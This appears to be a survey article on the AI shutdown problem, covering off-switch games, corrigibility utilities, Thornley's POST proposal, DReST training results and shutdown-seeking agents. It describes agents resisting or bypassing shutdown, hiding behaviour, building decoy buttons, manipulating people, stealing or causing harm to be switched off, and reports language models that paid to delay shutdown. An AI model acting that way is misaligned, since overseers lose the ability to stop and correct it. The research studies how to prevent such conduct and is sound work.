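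*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the assistant knows. In its File Deletion Game, a human wants to delete some files and knows which version of the operating system is running. The assistant has a piece of code and knows whether it is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations of operating system and code are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

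| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human learns nothing about the code. The human's best response is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code would average −1, and to allow it on version 2.0, where it would average +2, for an expected payoff of 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The human then knows that a request means modern code, and refuses it on version 1.0. This raises the expected payoff to 7/4, the most the two can get without talking to each other. So a perfectly rational human and an assistant with the same goal can do best when the assistant sometimes bypasses the switch.

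Giving the human more information can make the assistant act without asking more often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always waits when the human sees only the first digit, and the payoff is 1. When the human sees the full version number, the highest possible payoff rises to 4/3, but to reach it the assistant must run one of the two types of code without asking. If it always waited, the payoff would be 7/6.

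An assistant that can report everything it has observed can always defer to the human without lowering the payoff. In the File Deletion Game, it would name the type of code, and the human would then allow exactly the two good combinations, for a payoff of 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that when communication is limited, adding to it can make the assistant defer less. In some games, a single extra possible message changes the assistant's best policy from always deferring to almost never deferring. They assume one round, a rational human and no penalty for asking the human.

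### Putting obedience above the task

An assistant that maximises expected payoff will bypass the switch whenever doing so increases that payoff. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no single reward function can meet all five demands of Soares and colleagues across a class of environments. These environments contain an off action that leads to zero reward forever, a way for the agent to tamper with its reward, and catastrophic states that mistakenly carry positive reward.

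Nayebi therefore gives the agent five utilities. In order of weight, they reward it for waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task cannot make up for disobedience. For example, if the weights are 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and task utility lies between −1 and 1, acting without approval changes the first utility from +1 to −1, which lowers the weighted total by 1.4. Lying, causing irreversible effects and doing the task could together raise the total by at most 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.3, so the agent waits for approval.

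Nayebi proves that, in a single round, an agent following the best policy under such weights always waits, however poor the human's judgment. Waiting then no longer depends on uncertainty, but the agent may do worse at its task. In the File Deletion Game, an assistant that must wait and can't send messages gets 1 instead of 7/4. Nayebi's agent can send truthful messages, so it could get 2 if it were able to name the type of code.

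A designer would have to train a system to estimate these utilities, and the estimates will contain errors. Nayebi's bound on the chance of a violation in one round grows in proportion to the error. With the weights above, a combined error of 0.001 in the estimates and the planning gives a bound of 2.3 per cent.

The theorem for many rounds needs much stronger conditions. Each safety margin must exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and M is the largest total utility possible in one round. The smallest margin is less than the fourth weight, which is less than a quarter of M because the three weights above it are larger. The condition can therefore hold only if 2γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1/4, so γ must be below 1/9. Even at 1/9, an agent gives a reward two steps ahead only about 1 per cent of its full weight. As stated, the theorem doesn't cover agents that plan far ahead, which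 have the most reason to resist shutdown.

Nayebi shows that a corrigible assistant can still do harm on balance, for instance if its overseer approves harmful actions. If an attacker could have rewritten the agent, no general procedure can determine whether it will ever disobey, but it is feasible to check whether it disobeys within a limited number of steps.

### Counting the interrupted time

How much these designs reduce performance depends on what the score includes. Suppose a robot scores 1 point per step for ten steps. Its operator has a 50% chance of stopping it after the fourth step, and the robot can block the switch beforehand but loses 1 point by doing so.

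| What the score counts | Accepts the stop | Blocks the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Reward actually earned | 7 | 9 |
| Utility indifference: reward plus compensation | 10 | 9 |
| Safe interruptibility: reward if nobody interrupted | 10 | 9 |
| Off-switch game: value to an operator who stops only harmful work | 7 | 3 |
| Nayebi's task utility alone | 7 | 9 |

Under utility indifference and safe interruptibility, the compliant robot keeps its full score of 10 only because the score includes work it never did. The work it does is still worth only 7 on average. In the off-switch game, the compliant robot scores higher than one that blocks the switch, without any such adjustment. This is because the fourth row assumes that the operator intervenes only when the last six steps would each be worth −1, so blocking the switch lowers the score. If the operator stopped the robot for no good reason, blocking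 would be worth 9 again. Nayebi's robot accepts the stop and the lower task score because the utility for obedience outweighs the difference.

*Enter the Matrix* (2017) reports both kinds of score for one trained agent in a small grid world. Without interruptions, the agent earned a reward of 9,967. When a human interrupted it 50 times, it earned 5,655 and never disabled the button, because it had experienced no interruptions in training. The interruptions reduced the reward it received by 43 per cent, but did not change what its policy would earn undisturbed.

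A higher reward may also be a sign of misconduct. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later earns reward for serving drinks to anyone wearing one. Without a correction, it gives everybody a wristband, and its expected total reward is 0.99. With a correction that cancels the effect on later sales, it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and its expected reward, excluding the correction, is about 0.50.

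Leaving interruptions out of the score removes the agent's reason to prepare for them. Orseau and Armstrong consider a robot that is switched off for an hour every night at 2 a.m. Its owners would want it to finish or secure its work beforehand, but if it acts as though nobody will ever interrupt it, it might pick up a heavy box at 1:59. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

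## Can an agent be capable without caring how long it runs?

Utility indifference and safe interruptibility give a robot no reason to prepare for shutdown. Another approach aims for an agent that expects a shutdown but has no preference about when it comes. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems that suggest few capable agents will lack such a preference by default.

### Three theorems about a shutdown button

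Under the six conditions of the First Theorem, the result mentioned earlier, an agent will reliably try to prevent or cause a press of its shutdown button, depending on whether it prefers the future it expects without a press or with one. Suppose the chance of a press is 50 per cent if the agent leaves the button alone, 10 per cent if it tries to prevent a press and 90 per cent if it tries to cause one. The conditions imply that the agent doesn't object to interference in itself, so it picks the option that makes its preferred future most likely.

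This result would not apply to an agent with no preference between the two futures, but the Second Theorem shows that such indifference is rare. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it prefers more facts to fewer between runs of the same length. Each run yields between 0 and 5 facts, so there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two, it must prefer a short run with four facts to that long run. Each long run can therefore tie with at most one short run, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

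Interfering with a shutdown button takes time and energy, which might deter an agent. The Third Theorem concerns how much an agent will give up to interfere. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts at step two than 50 at step one, and an extra step with no discoveries makes no difference to it. Then it will also give up 50 facts at step one to prevent a shutdown at step two, so that it can discover 101 facts at that step. More patient agents will give up more, but an agent with no patience is of little use.

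| Condition | What it requires of the agent | Theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is on offer | 1, 2, 3 |
| Transitivity | If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z | 1, 2, 3 |
| Backward Induction | It predicts what it would do at the next step and uses this to choose now | 1 |
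| Better Chances | It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y | 1 |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between outcomes it is indifferent between makes no difference to it | 1 |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It doesn't care whether it interfered with the button, only what follows | 1 |
| Completeness | For any two options, it prefers one or is exactly indifferent | 2, 3 |
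| Pareto Indifference | It is indifferent between runs with the same utility at every step and the same shutdown time | 3 |
| Patience | It will sometimes accept less now for more later | 3 |

An agent that never interferes with its button must break at least one of these conditions. Utility indifference breaks Option Set Independence. Training an agent to dislike interfering would break Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, but Thornley doubts this is enough. An agent trained not to block the button might still hide its behaviour, make threats or build a decoy button, and it might interfere despite its dislike if it had an unusually large amount to gain.

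*Revisiting the shutdown problem* presents agents that care how they respond to a request as less of a concern. It gives the example of a dog that would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when asked. An agent's general preferences need not determine what it does once someone has made a request. The example makes obedience look ordinary, but doesn't answer Thornley's doubt about whether trained obedience would hold in unfamiliar situations.

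Thornley's own proposal gives up Completeness.

### Four runs

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, a condition abbreviated as POST. Preference is defined by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

Suppose a library robot has four possible runs. In a short run it shelves three or five books, and in a long run it shelves four or nine.

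| Choice | Robot that satisfies POST |
|---|---|
| Short with 3 or short with 5 | always short with 5 |
| Long with 4 or long with 9 | always long with 9 |
| Either short run or either long run | random |

If its preferences were complete, the robot could be indifferent in at most two of the four pairs of one short run and one long run. Under POST, it lacks a preference in all four. No single utility scale can represent this, because the short run with five books would need the same utility as each of the long runs, yet the long run with nine books would need a higher utility than the long run with four.

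Thornley compares the pattern to choosing ice cream. Someone may be undecided between pistachio and mint, stay undecided when the mint comes with chocolate chips, and still prefer mint with chips to plain mint. The person would choose pistachio if the mint became bad enough, but the robot has no preference between a short run and a long one, however much better or worse either becomes.

The proposal is meant as a backup in case an agent's other goals turn out wrong. Keeping a user happy and manipulating the user can both delay shutdown, so whether an action counts as resisting shutdown depends on what people want. The length of a run is much easier to observe and reward correctly than resistance to shutdown.

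### From choosing at random to allowing shutdown

Thornley argues that a robot that chooses at random between short and long runs need not resist shutdown half the time, because a competent agent in the real world never chooses between guaranteed run lengths. Whatever it does, it has some chance of being shut down early and some chance of being shut down late, so its choice affects only those odds.

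In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that cares only about paperclips can either allow shutdown or give up making one paperclip to raise its chance of running longer.

| | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if the run lasts one step | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if the run lasts two steps | 3 | 2 |
| Chance that it lasts two steps | 10% | 90% |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A POST agent has no preference between running for different lengths of time, and at each length it makes one more paperclip by allowing shutdown. Thornley adds the assumption that competent agents don't give anything up to change the odds between outcomes when they have no preference between them. If a spinning wheel decides which ice cream you get and you have no preference among the flavours, you won't bribe the vendor to bias the wheel. The POST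 agent therefore won't change how long it is likely to run if doing so makes the result worse at some length and better at none. Thornley calls this property Neutrality, and it leads the agent to allow shutdown.

Neutrality rules out resisting shutdown only when resistance has a drawback of this kind. An agent might still block shutdown by accident, for example by building a paperclip factory on top of its shutdown button because that was the most convenient site. Thornley suggests having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance.

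The case is harder if surviving an attempt to resist shutdown would be evidence that the agent is powerful and can make ten paperclips at the second step. Resisting then gives the better result if the agent runs longer, and Neutrality does not settle whether it resists. Thornley argues that succeeding with very little effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would make only a feeble attempt. In the paper's example, this lowers the chance of an early shutdown from 90 per cent to 89.99 per cent. The agent might also build other agents that resist. Thornley expects it to copy itself instead, because copying is easy and the copies would be neutral too, but this prediction is not part of the proof.

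Neutral agents can also exploit uncertainty about the future. An agent with utility indifference would do something similar by building an arm to press its own button after bad news. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a longer run would bring 3 dollars or nothing, and people are likely to shut the agent down early only if the 3 dollars are coming. Before the toss, the agent could build a machine that resists shutdown in that case. A larger share of long runs would then bring the 3 dollars, and in Thornley's example the average total for long runs rises from 2.50 to 3.33 dollars. Thornley expects the problem to be small in practice because the agent has this reason to resist only before the coin lands, so it has to commit to resisting in advance, which takes resources.

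To show that neutral agents can still plan ahead, Thornley derives a stronger rule from further conditions. The agent adds up the expected utility it would get at each possible length of its run, ignoring how its actions affect the probabilities of those lengths. Suppose it can either take 1 dollar at the first step or invest, which earns nothing at the first step and 3 dollars at the second. If it takes the dollar, it has 1 dollar whether it runs for one step or two, so the sum is 1 + 1 = 2. Investing gives 0 + 3 = 3, so it invests.

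Designers can give some run lengths more weight than others. If they gave enough weight to runs that end at 2 a.m., a robot that is shut down at that hour every night would have a reason to put down a heavy box at 1:59. This robot would act as though it could not change the chance of shutdown, while a robot with utility indifference acts as though that chance were zero.

### Exploitation and lasting preferences

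An agent with incomplete preferences can be led into bad trades. Suppose the library robot is about to begin the long run with nine books. Someone offers it the short run with five instead and, if it accepts, offers to swap that for the long run with four. The robot has no preference in either trade. If it decides each one at random, it has a one in four chance of ending up with four books instead of nine. Philosophers use the term "money pump" for a series of trades that leaves an agent paying for something it could have had free. An agent that foresaw such losses might fill in its missing preferences, and could then start to resist shutdown.

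Thornley replies that the agent can make a plan and stick to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. For example, the robot could refuse any run that is worse than one it has already given up. Some philosophers consider this irrational because it lets the past affect the agent's preference between the options in front of it. Thornley answers that an engineer only needs to know whether an agent can behave this way, and it clearly can.

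The robot may also never face these trades. If its real choices are always between lotteries that include every length, Thornley's stronger rule ranks all of them, so the robot's preferences are complete over the options it actually faces. But that rule breaks another standard condition, Independence, which says that a preference between two options must not reverse when both are mixed with the same third outcome. Agents that violate Independence can be money-pumped too. Thornley expects that changing their own preferences will be difficult for agents and use up resources, and thinks people could make it harder. These replies show that an agent need not abandon POST, but experiments are needed to find out whether a trained agent would keep it.

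### Rewarding variety in run length

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, proposed a way to train such agents. The agent plays the same small game many times in a row, and its reward for a given length of run shrinks the more often it has already chosen that length. The method's name is DReST, for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories". The reward for collecting a coin is

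λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here i is the number of the current run in the series, N is how many times the agent has chosen this length before, and k is the number of lengths available. c is the coin's value, m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent whose first ten runs were all long gets 0.59 times the basic reward for another long run and 1.69 times for a short one.

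The agent can't remember its earlier runs, so it can't alternate between short and long ones. Its best policy is to choose the length at random and then do as well as possible within that length. Over 64 runs, an agent that collected everything available would receive a total reward of about 19 if it always chose the long run, and about 67 on average if it chose each length half the time. Thornley and colleagues prove that every policy with the highest expected reward chooses each length half the time and does as well as possible within it.

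They measure the result with two scores. The usefulness of a policy is

Σ Pr(length) × (average coins at that length ÷ most coins possible at that length)

and its neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length, in bits:

−Σ Pr(length) × log₂ Pr(length)

With two lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Applying both scores to the library robot shows how usefulness differs from an ordinary total.

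| Policy | Average books | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always long, shelves 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Always short, shelves 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Random length, shelves 9 or 5 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Random length, shelves 9 or 3 | 6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Always long, shelves 4 | 4 | 0.44 | 0 |

A measure that adds up rewards ranks the first robot highest because it runs for longer. Under usefulness, the first three robots all get the maximum score because each does everything possible in the time it has. A robot that accepts an early shutdown therefore doesn't score as less capable, even without credit for work it never did.

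### Gridworlds, networks and language models

The first experiments used small grids with coins of value 1, 2 and 3. In the main example, a run lasted four steps unless the agent stepped on a button that added four more. The most valuable coin the agent could reach was worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward, for 131,072 runs each. They used a simple algorithm called REINFORCE, because standard versions of methods like Q-learning can't learn to choose at random.

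The DReST agents scored 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness, while the ordinary agents scored 0.20 and 0.94. Exact knowledge of m was unnecessary. In a separate test without the correction based on m, neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when one length offered ten times as much as the other, though a neutrality of 0.5 still allows an agent to choose the same length about 89 per cent of the time.

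*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models. Cullen and colleagues trained networks with PPO and another common algorithm, A2C, and tested them on grids they had not seen. Neutrality was 0.75 and 0.77, compared with 0 for networks trained on an ordinary reward. Usefulness was 0.74 with both algorithms, 11 and 17 per cent higher than with the ordinary reward. The ordinary networks had done better on the training grids, so Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST networks from learning those grids too closely.

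The language models received prompts that offered a choice of shutdown time and quality of work. One prompt offered shutdown after 50,000 steps with an analysis scoring 5 or 3, or after 100,000 steps with an analysis scoring 9 or 7. A second set of prompts tested whether the models would accept a lower score to delay shutdown. In one, an action raised the chance of the longer run from 35 to 75 per cent but lowered the score by 2 points whichever run occurred. The action still raised the expected score from 5.10 to 5.50, so a model that maximised expected score would take it, while a model neutral about run length would refuse.

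In October 2026, an update to *Towards shutdownable agents* replaced its first language-model results, which had depended partly on the order of the options. The earlier version had reported nearly perfect neutrality for two smaller models, and a fall from 0.62 to 0.30 in one model's average probability of paying to influence its shutdown. The new tests used different models, shuffled the options and let the models reason before answering. These models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for neutrality, where perfectly random choice would score about 0.90, and at least 0.99 for usefulness.

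| Model | Pays to delay shutdown, ordinary training | Pays, DReST | Pays for a small gain, ordinary training | Pays for a small gain, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

Training on random choice thus made all four models less willing to give something up for a longer run, although the training included no such trades. More randomness alone would not explain this, because it would push answers towards 50 per cent, and two of the models fell below 50 per cent when the gain was small. The DReST models still took the action at least 95 per cent of the time when it improved the work at one run length without harming it at the other.

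On the main test, however, all four DReST models still paid in about two-thirds or more of their answers. Thornley's argument requires agents that never pay in this way, so learning to choose lengths at random has not yet been enough to make these models neutral. The tests also asked models to pick from written options, which is very different from having to notice, unprompted, that an action would delay shutdown.

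### What the usefulness score leaves out

A robot that always stops early and shelves five books gets the same usefulness score as one that shelves nine, but a library would prefer the second. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected total would better match the everyday meaning of usefulness, and they leave testing it to future work. In the first gridworld, an agent that collects the best coin at each length and chooses the length at random averages 2.5, while one that always takes the long run gets 3.

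This difference bears on a dispute about the drawbacks of technical solutions to the shutdown problem. Thornley and colleagues report a small "shutdownability tax", meaning that DReST agents need few extra training runs to become useful. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that these solutions impose a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance. Both could be right, because a score that compares only runs of equal length doesn't measure losses from stopping early.

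The way the score handles accidents is a more serious gap. If a fatal accident counts as the end of a run, an agent that walks into lava at step ten is compared only with other ten-step runs and can still get a perfect usefulness score. But avoiding such accidents is part of what a delivery robot or a self-driving car has to do.

Thornley's remedy is to define shutdown as the arrival of a particular signal, so a wrecked robot that never receives the signal counts as having a long run with poor results. In one example, a rubbish-collecting robot will receive the signal at step five whatever it does. If it crosses a busy road at once, it has an even chance of a utility of 4 or 0, which averages 2. Waiting for the traffic to clear gives it 3, so it waits. The usefulness score could treat accidents the same way if it sorted runs by when the signal came.

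This doesn't help when the agent's own misconduct leads people to send the signal. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn 1 dollar by working or steal 2 dollars. If it is still running at the next step, it earns another 100 dollars. The chance of shutdown before then is 1 per cent if it works and 99 per cent if it steals.

| | Work | Steal |
|---|---|---|
| Total if shut down early | 1 | 2 |
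| Total if it continues | 101 | 102 |
| Expected total | 100 | 3 |

Stealing is better by a dollar at each length, so a neutral agent steals, and this policy scores higher on usefulness. Here an agent that cared about running longer would behave better and earn more. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to count theft as a loss, since it will not resist. That is a reasonable answer for mistakes people notice and can repair, but retraining comes too late if the first reckless act does irreversible harm.

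### Agents that want to be switched off

A designer could also make an agent prefer shutdown, instead of removing its preference about it. Martin and colleagues showed that an agent with only negative rewards seeks death when it can, and suggested that such rewards could act as a built-in tripwire. While the agent is too weak to shut itself down, it tries to keep its penalties small. If it becomes capable enough to get past the barriers around it, it shuts itself down.

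*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) objects that an agent like this is fairly safe but not very useful, because it will shut down instead of doing its tasks. To get any work out of it, people have to keep it from causing its own shutdown and offer shutdown as a reward for the work.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that developers could train this goal by reinforcement learning, that it avoids some of the dangerous subgoals other goals produce, and that it creates tripwires for dangerous capabilities. For example, developers could put the means of shutdown behind a security system they believed the agent could not break. If the agent then shut itself down, they would learn that it could break such systems, and it would no longer be running.

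The main objection is that misbehaviour may be the quickest way to get switched off. Suppose a library robot loses 1 point at every step until shutdown, and its operator switches it off after ten steps of honest work, but after only one if it sets fire to a shelf. The robot loses 10 points by working honestly and 1 by setting the fire, so deterring it takes a penalty of more than 9 points for the fire. The designer would need a large enough penalty for every kind of damage that alarms people, including kinds nobody has thought of. If small offences brought only a warning, the robot would have a reason to commit large ones. Thornley and colleagues add that it might try to make sure nobody could ever turn it back on, and do serious harm in the process.

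Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome the worry that such systems would manipulate people into shutting them down. A general reply is that any goal that depends on what people do gives an agent some reason to manipulate them. People can also immediately give a shutdown-seeking agent what it wants, whereas an agent that wants money or influence may keep asking for more. If the shutdown-seeking agent could easily switch itself off, it would have little reason to threaten anyone, but it would also have no reason to work.

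*Revisiting the shutdown problem* questions whether seeking shutdown is always a fault. Its version of the problem drops the requirement that an agent must not bring about its own shutdown, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage people to stop it. This reasoning does not defend an agent that does harm in order to be shut down.
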